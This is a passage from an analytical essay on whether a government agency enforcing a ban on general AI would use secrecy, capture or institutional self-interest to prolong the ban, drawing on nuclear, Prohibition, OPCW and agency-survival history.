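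An audit can avoid some of these problems if the auditor checks facts instead of offering another opinion. For example, auditors could rerun the agency's tests on a sample of restricted models or measure how many deliberate violations its inspectors miss. The legislature would have to give auditors explicit authority to judge whether the agency's claims were true, a judgment the GAO saw no need to make in detail in 2004. Auditors would also need access to the models and the test data, some of which the government might classify.

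## How secrecy protects an agency from outside review

Auditors can check an agency's claims only if they can see the evidence, and an agency enforcing a ban on general AI would have good reasons to keep much of its evidence secret. Suppose its testers find that a restricted model can help design a pathogen. Publishing the test would show other people how to repeat it, so the agency classifies the result. Only people with a security clearance can then check it, and other scientists have to take the agency's word for the danger. If the agency grants the clearances or pays the reviewers, it also chooses who reviews its work. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and it could let the agency go on reporting a danger that no longer existed.

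### Weber and the Moynihan Commission

In an essay on bureaucracy reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Max Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing an expert, and argued that officials try to increase this advantage by hiding what they know and intend. He accepted that diplomacy and military planning require some secrecy. But he thought officials kept secrets far beyond those areas and resisted parliament's attempts to gather its own information, because a bureaucracy "naturally prefers a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament". He attributed this to a "sure power instinct", but that phrase only names a motive and is not evidence that officials have it.

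Weber made an exception for private business. He thought companies knew their own fields better than officials did, because a company loses money on its mistakes and an official usually does not. AI companies today also know their field better than officials do, but a ban would stop them from building the prohibited systems, and their knowledge of those systems would gradually go out of date.

In its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created in 1994 and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, described secrecy as a form of regulation. Moynihan explained in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997) that ordinary regulation governs how people behave through rules they can read, while secrecy governs what people may know and they cannot find out what it covers. This weakens the "fire alarms"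 on which Congress relies for oversight, which are complaints from people affected by an agency's decisions. A company can complain when it is refused a licence, but a scientist cannot complain about being denied a test result she has never heard of.

The commission gave a more mundane explanation than Weber's for why secrets last so long. About three million people in government and industry could classify information, while agencies had little incentive to declassify any and saw other work as more important. More than 1.5 billion pages of records over 25 years old were still classified. Evidence can therefore stay secret long after the reason for secrecy has gone, because nobody has reviewed it.

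The commission came closer to Weber's view in a historical appendix, *A Culture of Secrecy*, which suggests that agencies had come to hoard secrets as assets and to reveal them only in return for something. This would explain why a 1957 proposal for a central security office failed, though the commission admitted that the idea was conjecture.

### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme from 1947 to 1975, under a secrecy rule stricter than the one for other government information. An ordinary document becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing plutonium and similar materials, or on using those materials for energy is Restricted Data unless the government has released it. *A Description of the Current System*, a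 chapter of the National Academies' mid-1990s review of classification at the Energy Department, explained that the department treated such data as "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment it existed, even if nobody in government had helped to produce it.

A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from published papers would therefore possess a state secret. The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979, when it won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the courts never settled how far the rule applies to private citizens.

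The rule prevents people from publishing a dangerous design before an official has noticed it, but it also reverses the burden of proof. Officials need a reason to classify ordinary information, but Restricted Data stays secret unless somebody has a reason to release it. At the time of the National Academies' review, members of the public could demand that an agency reconsider an ordinary secret, but they had no equivalent right for Restricted Data and had to use freedom-of-information requests. Some volumes of the guide that told officials what to classify were also classified.

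Even with a security clearance, a scientist could see classified information only after showing a "need to know" it. This rule limits the damage a spy can do, but it also prevents a cleared expert from investigating a doubt when the relevant information belongs to a neighbouring programme.

Officials sometimes give up secrets voluntarily. After the Cold War, the Energy Department began an openness initiative and declassified the full list of American nuclear tests. A study it had sponsored also recommended releasing the size of every explosion, but the Defense Department had not agreed to release the sizes of tests after 1962.

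### The memorandum of April 1947

During and just after the Second World War, doctors working for the atomic bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body retained it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because the existing rules allowed it. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the project the next month, and in February one of its declassification officers overruled him. The officer warned that the report could lead to "a devastating lawsuit", according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in *The AEC's Reaction*.

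On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood made this decision a general policy. His memorandum asked officials to withhold, and classify as secret, any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). The commission's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical reports before release until at least April 1949. The notes to the Advisory Committee's *ACHRE Report* describe one case in which the insurance branch considered whether a report might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

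The commission publicly maintained that secrecy should be limited to what national security required. Another report on the injections, from 1950, became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

The memorandum is better evidence of motive than the Federal Bureau of Narcotics' budget figures, because Atomic Energy Commission officials wrote down that they were keeping secrets to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The Advisory Committee was still cautious about what they had meant, because it thought some of them might have believed that public opposition to the nuclear programme would itself endanger national security.

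The commission did not hide all of its medical research. The Advisory Committee found that the government rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people after about 1950. In 1955 the commission's own medical advisers estimated that less than 5 percent of its medical programme was classified.

The Atomic Energy Commission concealed evidence of harm to protect activities it wanted to continue, whereas an AI agency that wanted to prolong a ban would have to conceal evidence of safety. The memorandum shows that officials will use secrecy to protect their institution, but not that they will use it to keep a prohibition in force.

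The US Atomic Energy Commission's rules for releasing reports could mislead the public. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that human experiments have some prospect of helping the patient and that the patient consent. Officials could then declassify earlier experiments only if the experiments had met these conditions. The plutonium injections had not, so they stayed secret. Anyone who judged the programme from the released reports would have seen only the experiments that followed the rules. An agency enforcing an AI prohibition could mislead the public in the same way, without falsifying anything, by classifying its reassuring results and publishing the alarming ones.

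### How a reviewer can lose access

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret data, and the commission suspended his clearance, then voted 4 to 1 in June 1954 not to restore it.

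The charges against Oppenheimer concerned his past links with Communists but also his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The President had started the process and many people in Washington were afraid of spies, so the case does not show that the Atomic Energy Commission acted alone to silence a critic. But other advisers learned from it that they could lose their access too. Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer see the evidence he needed to judge the weapons programme. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been flawed.

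### The dispute over the Douma report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors see commercial and military secrets, so the convention has an annex on confidentiality. Employees must sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. Governments and companies would be much less willing to admit inspectors without these agreements, but they also restrict what an inspector can say in public after a disagreement with the organisation.

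On 7 April 2018 an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killed more than 40 people. An OPCW fact-finding team visited later that month. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The likely source was two gas cylinders found at apartment buildings. The team had no mandate to say who was responsible.

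Two months later, somebody leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He had concluded that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which supported Syria and Russia's claim that the attack had been staged. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had complained in June 2018 that a draft report overstated the evidence for chlorine. He argued that the traces of chlorinated compounds could have had other sources, and that toxicologists had doubted whether chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. The two men and their supporters accused OPCW management of suppressing these findings.

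The OPCW replied that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team and had worked with incomplete information, although Henderson disputed his exclusion from the team. Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. Fernando Arias, the director-general, said Henderson's assessment concerned who was responsible, so it belonged with a different team. An inquiry Arias ordered into the leaks concluded in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. Arias said they were not whistleblowers but individuals who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

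The inquiry examined who had broken the secrecy rules, so it could not settle whether Henderson was right about the cylinders. His supporters, including the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, wanted the organisation to let all the inspectors who had worked on the case present their evidence, but it did not.

In January 2023, a separate OPCW team charged with identifying those responsible found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and killed 43 people. The team had also examined the theory that the attack was staged and found no good evidence for it. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told Agence France-Presse that officials had coerced them into denying the chemical attack.

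The official account is therefore probably correct. But for several years confidentiality kept outsiders from seeing all the evidence, so they could not easily tell whether managers had rejected a weak assessment or suppressed a strong one. This damaged trust in the finding. The case is not good evidence of institutional self-interest, because the critics mainly alleged pressure from Western governments, three of which had bombed Syria a week after the attack.

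### Secrecy in the AI drafts

Some AI secrets would deserve protection for a long time. A working method for making a model design a pathogen and the parameters of a prohibited model are both dangerous because anyone who obtains them can use them. Overall test results are usually much less dangerous. An agency could often announce that a class of systems had passed its tests without revealing how it had tested them.

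The drafts make little use of this distinction. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would set up "standardized and classified testing" of advanced AI at the Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets. The department would also have to arrange independent assessments, but only "to the extent feasible", and these would be classified too. Each developer would receive a report on its own system, and Congress would receive recommendations based on the tests, updated at least once a year. The bill does not require the department to publish the results or declassify them later.

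This would matter less under the bill than under a ban on general AI. The bill would let developers keep building advanced systems, so they could still run their own tests. A ban might leave no legal copy of a prohibited system outside the agency's control.

MIRI has also published a treaty draft online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of its leaders. The draft's article on *Research Restriction Verification* would let the treaty's agency place auditors inside high-risk organisations and interview researchers. The agency would report what it learned to the treaty's Executive Council, keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The stated aim of this confidentiality is to protect the people and states under inspection, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the reports.

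Under the same article, governments would set up secure systems to report and contain accidental discoveries in the restricted areas. This resembles the Restricted Data rule. If a researcher found a way to make general AI safe that also revealed how to build it, the discovery would go first to the bodies enforcing the ban. Containing the discovery might be right, but those bodies would then control the best evidence that their work was no longer needed.

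Few people would be qualified to disagree with the agency. A note to the draft cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. The draft would also allow the agency to monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked in restricted fields, a group that would include its most competent potential critics.

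Government testing institutes already have to decide what to publish. In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It named the models and gave their scores, but some tests were private, so outsiders could repeat only part of the work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, was based on tests of more than 30 models, but it mostly described trends across them instead of giving full results for each.

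Both institutes have good reasons to withhold test questions, since developers could train their models to pass them and some questions contain dangerous information. They also rely on companies for early access to models, which gives them a reason to be discreet that is unrelated to safety. Neither enforces a ban, so their choices are only weak evidence of how an enforcement agency would behave.

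### Which remedies would reveal that the danger had passed

The Moynihan Commission proposed a statute under which information would stay classified for at most ten years unless the agency certified that it still needed protection. After 30 years the government would have to release it unless someone showed that release would cause harm. The commission also proposed a national declassification centre and an oversight office independent of the agencies that classify information.

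Deadlines can work even when agencies resist them. An executive order of 1995 introduced automatic declassification for most records after 25 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) reported that declassification was faster than ever, although many agencies were openly defying the rules. But 20 years after the commission's report, a witness from the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for access to government records, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out.

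Even ten years would be too long to keep AI test results secret. By then the results would describe obsolete systems, and the ban might have lasted ten years longer than necessary. A deadline of one or two years for releasing them would be more useful, provided someone outside the agency decided whether to extend it. The National Academies recommended "high fences around narrow areas" for nuclear secrets, meaning strict protection for a small amount of information. An AI agency could do the same by protecting its methods and releasing its conclusions.

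Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American departments, can examine classified files, so they could find out whether officials had hidden a result or classified it to avoid embarrassment. But most of their work concerns waste, fraud and broken rules, and they would need expert help to judge whether an AI system was safe. Their independence is also limited. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and the heads of some departments can stop an audit on national security grounds if they notify Congress.

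Protected disclosure would allow employees to take secret evidence to a legislative committee without losing their jobs or facing prosecution. It could expose deliberate suppression, which the other remedies might miss. But it depends on an employee who has seen the evidence, disagrees with the agency and is willing to report it. There may be few such people in an agency where most staff believe in its mission. The Douma dispute also shows that a dissenting inspector can be wrong, so the committee would need its own experts to judge the complaint.

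Outside reviewers with security clearances are the most promising remedy, and they have already shown that one secret danger was smaller than people feared. American officials once worried that the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons would deteriorate after about 50 years, which would have strengthened the case for a large new factory. The weapons laboratories studied the problem, and JASON, a group of independent scientists, reviewed their work and reported in *Pit Lifetime* (2007) that most types of core would last at least 100 years. The government published the conclusion and kept the details of the weapons secret.

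The laboratories had reached a similar conclusion themselves, so JASON did not have to overcome an agency that was hiding good news. JASON also depends on government contracts. In 2019 the Defense Department let its main contract with the group lapse, and the group survived because the nuclear weapons agency gave it a new one. Reviewers of an AI ban would be more secure if the legislature chose and paid them and a different department handled their clearances. They would also need a legal right to publish their conclusions without the agency's approval.

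The reviewers should publish how many tests the agency has run and how many produced alarming results, since these two numbers would not help anyone build a dangerous system. Suppose a class of AI systems has become safe, but each test still has a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm. If the agency runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). An agency that released only alarming results would probably have something to release, and outsiders might take it as proof that the danger persisted. If they knew that the other 19 tests had found nothing, they would see that error alone could be expected to produce one alarm.

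## When an agency gains by letting the banned activity return

An agency may gain when its ban ends. Inspectors who enforce a ban look for a few hidden offenders, but an agency that licenses the same activity has to examine every applicant, inspect every site, collect fees and defend its refusals on appeal. This work grows with the industry, so licensing could support a larger agency than the ban did. An agency that cared only about its size might want to relax a ban on general AI, perhaps before it was safe. This is the most serious objection to the claim that an agency would keep a ban going for the agency's own benefit.

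Whether the objection holds depends on who gets the licensing work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 100 staff under a ban and would have 150 if it ran the licensing system that replaced it. If the sponsor gave licensing to another body, the agency would keep only 40 staff, to pursue companies that operated without a licence. With a 50 percent chance of getting the work, it could expect 95 staff (half of 150 plus half of 40), slightly fewer than under the ban. It gains on average only if its chance is above about 55 percent, and officials who dislike risk would want better odds.

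### Alcohol before and after repeal

National prohibition of alcohol began in the United States in January 1920. It largely ended the Treasury's work of regulating and taxing the liquor trade, according to *Prohibition Unit*, a history by ATF, the federal bureau that now polices guns, explosives and the illegal trade in alcohol and tobacco. The Treasury instead got a Prohibition Unit, which became a separate Bureau of Prohibition in 1927. The Bureau employed 4,300 people at its peak, according to ATF's *Bureau of Prohibition*.

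The U.S. Congress's *Prohibition Reorganization Act of 1930* moved the enforcement staff to a new bureau in the Justice Department at the same grade and pay. The Treasury kept a Bureau of Industrial Alcohol to supervise legal uses, such as medicine and manufacturing. Time's *National Affairs Transfer Talk* reports that Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon recommended the legislation to Congress, so he seems to have been willing to lose a large but troublesome bureau.

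The Bureau's leaders did want it to grow. In 1930 Time reported that the Treasury officials in charge of enforcement had long called for "More men. More money." and that their successors at the Justice Department were already asking for the same.

However, there is little sign that the Bureau campaigned against repeal. Organised resistance came from private groups such as the Anti-Saloon League. Congress proposed the repeal amendment in February 1933 and sent it to state conventions, where the Bureau had no formal role. According to Time's *PROHIBITION*, the Bureau's last director, Alfred Dalrymple, personally opposed repeal, which would cost him his job. Yet he wanted the government to license distilleries at once so they could build up stocks, saying "There's no use to kid ourselves". He may have given up only because repeal already looked certain, so his attitude in 1933 is weak evidence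 of what he would have done if he had thought he could prevent it.

In August 1933, four months before repeal, President Franklin Roosevelt merged the Bureau of Prohibition into the Justice Department's new Division of Investigation under J. Edgar Hoover. Time's *The Cabinet First Shuffle* reports that the government dismissed all 1,800 agents and rehired 1,000. In May 1934 an executive order moved the remaining enforcement work back to the Treasury, which combined it with the regulation of the legal trade in a new Alcohol Tax Unit.

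According to the Bureau of Internal Revenue's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1934), the Justice Department transferred 618 investigators to the Treasury, which had hired another 699 in the preceding ten weeks. At most about a third of the 1,800 agents of August 1933 therefore arrived by transfer, though some of the Treasury's direct hires may also have been former agents. Soon afterwards Senator Kenneth McKellar attached a rider to an appropriation act, aiming it at 1,195 of the unit's investigators. The theory behind it, according to Time's *LIQUOR*, was that most of the former prohibition agents were Republicans.

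The table compares federal alcohol staff before and after repeal. The 1933 figure of 1,633 other staff apparently covers only the Bureau of Industrial Alcohol, and the middle row is based on the assumption that this number had not changed by August.

| Date | Agents pursuing illegal alcohol | Other alcohol staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissals of August 1933 | 1,800 | 1,633 | 3,433 |
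| After the dismissals | 1,000 | 1,633 | 2,633 |
| June 1934, after repeal | 1,316 | 1,992 | 3,308 |

The totals for 1933 are too low because they leave out the Prohibition Bureau's clerks and managers. Legalisation therefore did not immediately produce a larger workforce than the ban had supported, and the Alcohol Tax Unit was much smaller than the old Bureau at its peak of 4,300. But legalisation did reverse some of the cuts made while repeal was approaching.

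The kind of work changed more than the amount. In June 1934 the unit had 1,494 field staff to supervise the legal trade, including 655 "storekeeper-gaugers" stationed at distilleries and warehouses to measure the spirits. The field staff oversaw 805 wineries and 6,666 wholesale liquor dealers. Some of this work predated repeal, since the unit also oversaw almost 5,900 hospitals, laboratories and schools that used untaxed alcohol, which had been legal under Prohibition.

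Repeal did not end the illegal trade either. Legal distillers had to rebuild their plants and had little whiskey to sell, while bootleggers had large stocks, according to ATF's *Alcohol Tax Unit*. Illegal distillers can also undercut legal liquor because they don't pay tax. The unit's branch laboratories tested 83,701 samples in the year to June 1935, almost 50% more than the year before. The Bureau of Internal Revenue's *Report of Commissioner of Internal Revenue* attributed the rise to stronger enforcement. Licensing general AI would probably also leave illegal activity to police, because some developers would try to avoid the fees and tests.

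In the 1934 report, the commissioner asked for substantially more staff to supervise the legal trade and said the force pursuing the illegal trade was inadequate. Officials thus asked for more staff both under the ban and after repeal. These requests show that they wanted a larger agency or thought the work required one, but not that they preferred a ban.

The largest gain was in tax revenue. The Bureau of Internal Revenue recorded that federal liquor taxes rose from $43.2 million in fiscal year 1933 to $258.9 million in 1934, although spirits were legal for less than seven months of that year. The Prohibition Bureau had spent a little over $100 million in its entire 13 years. The revenue gave Congress a reason to end Prohibition, because the government needed money badly during the Depression. But the tax went to the government as a whole and the Alcohol Tax Unit could not keep it, so the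 agents had hardly any reason to want repeal for the revenue.

The unit's scope did grow later, as it took on criminal enforcement of the 1934 and 1938 gun laws, then rules on labels and advertising, and in 1951 tobacco taxes. But it had to share oversight of the legal liquor trade with other bodies. According to TTB, the Treasury bureau that now collects alcohol taxes, a separate Federal Alcohol Control Administration lasted 20 months, and its successor operated independently within the Treasury. The FBI kept investigating shipments from wet states to dry ones until 1936, according to the National Archives.

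The alcohol case therefore supports only part of the objection. Legalisation created lasting public employment and a great deal of revenue, but the agency that had enforced the ban disappeared and many of its agents lost their jobs. In 1932 an agent could reasonably have expected repeal to help the Treasury but leave him worse off.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from owning reactors or the fissile material that fuels them, giving the federal government a monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission enforced this ban while building reactors and weapons itself, and it remained in place when the law later changed.

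The commission helped end the monopoly. In 1951 it let teams of chemical and electricity companies study its reactor data, and in 1953 it recommended a law that would allow private ownership of nuclear power plants. President Eisenhower asked for such a law in February 1954, and that August Congress passed one that let companies own reactors under a licence from the commission.

The change had other causes too. The Soviet Union and Britain were both working on nuclear power, American companies were asking for access, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote much of the new law. But the commission also pushed for the change, while the simple claim about self-interest predicts that it would have opposed it.

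The commission had little to lose by relaxing the monopoly. Weapons took most of its budget and stayed under its control, and the government owned the reactor fuel until 1964. The new law also added a licensing programme to the commission's existing work. Unlike a safety ban, the monopoly had been created by Congress mainly to protect military secrets, so officials could relax it without admitting that a danger had been exaggerated.

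The commission's new interest in nuclear power soon affected its judgment of safety. In June 1956 its reactor safety advisers reported that they lacked enough information to be confident that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could operate safely. The commission approved construction two months later and at first withheld the advisers' report from the public. George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker recount the dispute in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, noting that the reactor would still need separate approval to operate. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

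The accident does not prove that the permit was a mistake, because engineers changed the design during construction and the immediate cause was a loose piece of metal that blocked the coolant. But the commission had overridden its own advisers to help a project it wanted to succeed. The 1954 law required it both to promote and to regulate nuclear power. Congress eventually decided that one agency could not do both well, and in 1974 it voted to abolish the commission and give its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

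An AI agency with a similar double duty could make the same kind of error. If its sponsor promised it a large licensing programme once general AI was safe, its leaders would have a reason to conclude that it was safe.

### Why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not chase growth

The NRC is evidence that licensing work doesn't necessarily make an agency eager to approve things. For decades critics have accused it of approving too little, although it has more to gain from licensing than most agencies. The companies it regulates pay for most of its budget, which has been a little under $1 billion a year. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and applicants pay by the hour for the time staff spend on their designs.

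The fee system explains part of this. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the NRC then sets fees to recover it. Suppose reactors have to cover $500 million of the budget. With 100 reactors, each would pay $5 million; with 125, each would pay $4 million, and the NRC would have no more money. New reactors would help the agency only if Congress responded to the extra work by raising the budget. Hourly charges do not reward approval either, since a review that ends in refusal costs the applicant as much as an equally long one that ends in a licence.

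Fear of blame probably influences regulators more than money does. If the NRC approves a reactor that melts down, everyone will know whom to blame. If it delays a safe reactor for five years, a power company may burn gas instead, but the people harmed by the air pollution will never connect it with the delay. An official who wanted a quiet career would therefore ask for one more study, regardless of how the delay affected the agency's budget.

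Critics can point out that the NRC had been operating for 48 years before any reactor went from a first application to commercial operation under it. That reactor, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, opened in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million developing its first design and preparing an application of some 12,000 pages. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in 2023.

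But the NRC has also approved many reactors that nobody built. From 2012 it issued combined construction and operating licences for 14 large reactors, and only the two at Vogtle have been completed. South Carolina utilities spent about $9 billion on another two before abandoning them in 2017, when costs rose and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Cheap natural gas made most of the others unattractive. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in November 2023, ten months after the certification, because the expected price of its electricity had risen. The NRC may have added to the costs by requiring expensive designs, but it did not refuse these plants.

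The NRC was slow and expensive to deal with, but its caution was only one of several reasons the nuclear industry stayed small. Its record still counts against the idea that an agency will favour an industry because a larger industry would give the agency more to license.

Congress tried to change the agency's incentives with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, and to charge developers of advanced reactors less. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025 that refers to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. In October 2025 it cut the hourly fee for those developers by more than half, to about $150.

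President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. In it he blamed the NRC for excessive caution and told it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also ordered it to reconsider the radiation limits and completely revise its regulations by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Independent commissioners had normally served out their terms, so the dismissal showed the others that they could now lose their jobs for being cautious.

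Reviews did become faster. The NRC's staff had planned to spend 27 months reviewing TerraPower's application to build a reactor in Wyoming. They finished in about 18 months, in December 2025, and the commission approved construction in March 2026. Some of the speedup may have come from the quality of the application or from changes that began before the order. It will also take years of operation to learn whether the steps the NRC removed were useful.

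These changes show that a sponsor that controls an agency's mission, fees and leadership can push a cautious regulator towards approval within about two years. A legislature that wanted to relax a ban on general AI would have the same tools, but it could also use them to obtain an approval that the evidence did not justify.

### Regulatory capture

The opposite fear is that an agency will come to serve the companies it regulates, which is known as regulatory capture. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the American political scientist Marver Bernstein described it as a process of ageing. A scandal or crisis angers the public and leads to a new commission, which begins with energy and a sense of mission. The public then loses interest, but the commission still meets the industry every day, needs its cooperation and hears little from anyone else. In old age, it mainly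 protects the companies.

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, thought that regulatory agencies often served industry from the start. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) he argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists and campaigns, while consumers rarely organise because each loses only a little. Stigler thought that, apart from subsidies, companies most wanted the state to protect them from new competitors. For example, he found that states had set looser limits on truck weight where farms used more trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways.

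Bernstein's account is hard to test, because an agency that becomes less strict may have learned that its early rules were too harsh. Some regulation, such as pollution control, plainly costs the industry money, which is a problem for Stigler's account. Companies often influence regulators without controlling them.

The NRC has sometimes been lenient with companies that already had licences. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Inspectors then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

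The same agency was therefore slow to approve new designs and reluctant to close an old plant. One explanation is that both choices avoided a confrontation, since it is easier to ask an applicant for more information than to order a running plant to stop. This is simpler than Stigler's theory, which would explain both choices as protection for established companies. The owners of old plants were also the most likely buyers of new ones, so they had little reason to want slow approvals.

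Capture could also keep a ban on general AI in place. Companies selling tool AI might lose their customers if general AI became legal, so they would have a commercial reason to join those who support the ban on principle. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups favoured laws that closed bars on Sundays, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists from conviction. If the tool-AI companies also supplied the agency with engineers and data, the agency might hear their arguments more often than anyone else's.

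An AI agency would be most likely to defend its ban if another body would take over licensing, as happened to the Prohibition Bureau, or if its officials expected blame for accidents but no credit for the benefits of safe systems. It would be more likely to favour relaxing the ban early if it already had a duty to promote AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power, or if it could keep the fees it collected. Developers of general AI would be more likely to capture the agency after licensing began, when a few rich companies dealt with it every week, hired its staff at higher salaries and no longer attracted much public attention.

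The Sanders–Casar bill would have one department both enforce the ban and license advanced models, so its officials could reasonably expect to keep their jobs if the ban were relaxed. That would weaken their financial reason to defend the ban, and the department would have more work whenever it declared another class of systems safe enough to license. Officials who feared being blamed for a disaster would still have that reason to defend the ban.

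## How long agencies last, and some that outlived their purpose

The Bureau of Prohibition closed when its ban ended, but marijuana prohibition outlasted the Federal Bureau of Narcotics. The worry about a ban on general AI is mainly that the rule would outlive its purpose, while most of the research measures how long agencies last.

### Counting American agencies

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first large count of how many agencies survive. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), he listed 175 organisations that existed inside American executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, about 85 percent, still existed in 1973.

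Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that agencies close much more often. He used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies, and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. His article gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

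Both counts can be right, because they sample different agencies. Kaufman's method missed any agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950, since it was on neither list. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year, and five of them close after five years while the other five last forever. After 50 years it has created 500 agencies and 275 are open, including 250 permanent ones and the 25 newest temporary ones. A researcher who listed those 275 and returned 50 years later would find 250 of them, a survival rate of 91 percent, even though half the agencies the government creates close within five years.

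Lewis also defined death broadly. He counted an agency as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had changed, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. An agency that was only renamed, or that moved intact into a larger one, did not count as dead.

Lewis's definition of agency death covers closures that differ greatly in how much the government gives up. In 1995, Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, ending its staff's jobs and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency that year, but most of that agency's people and work moved to the Geological Survey.

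Lewis accepts the common belief that the federal government rarely gives up an authority once Congress has legislated for it, so his figures do not mean that 59 percent of the rules these agencies enforced had lapsed. If a future Congress closed an AI agency and moved its inspectors to the Department of Energy, the agency would have ended by his definition, but the ban would still be in force.

### Which agencies close, and when

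Lewis found that politics had a large effect on which agencies closed. An agency's risk of closing was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action. The American bill to ban superintelligence would create its department by statute, so a hostile president could not abolish it alone.

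Anthony Downs argued that agencies become safer as they age because they build up support among the people they serve. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 398 of the agencies, after removing temporary ones and making other corrections. By 1997, 227 of them, or 57 percent, had closed. The risk of closure began low, peaked when an agency was about five years old, and then mostly fell.

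Carpenter and Lewis explain this pattern with a model in which politicians learn about an agency from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until it has clearly failed more often than they would expect of an average agency. A new agency has not had time to fail that often. The worst agencies reach that point within a few years, and some agencies never do.

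The evidence that the risk falls later is stronger than the evidence that it rises early. In the most flexible test, the risk was clearly higher in year five than in several later years, including years 9, 10 and 13. The difference between years one and five was only weakly significant (p ≈ 0.10). Still, none of the results fit Downs's prediction that the risk is highest at the start.

The average risk of closure can fall over time even if no agency gets better at defending itself, because the most vulnerable agencies tend to close first. Suppose half of all agencies have a 10 percent chance of closing each year and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent. After 20 years most of the vulnerable agencies have closed, so the average among the survivors is about 2.2 percent.

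The harm from refusing a safe AI system, like the harm from delaying a safe reactor, is hard to see. If politicians do close agencies after visible failures, an unnecessary AI ban could therefore last a long time. An accident with a prohibited system might even help the agency enforcing the ban, if legislators blamed the developer and gave the inspectors more money.

Carpenter and Lewis also found fewer closures when the budget deficit was large, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. They suggest that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance, move the agency's programmes and buy off its supporters. A legislature that waited until a budget crisis to close an obsolete AI agency might therefore be unable to afford the closure.

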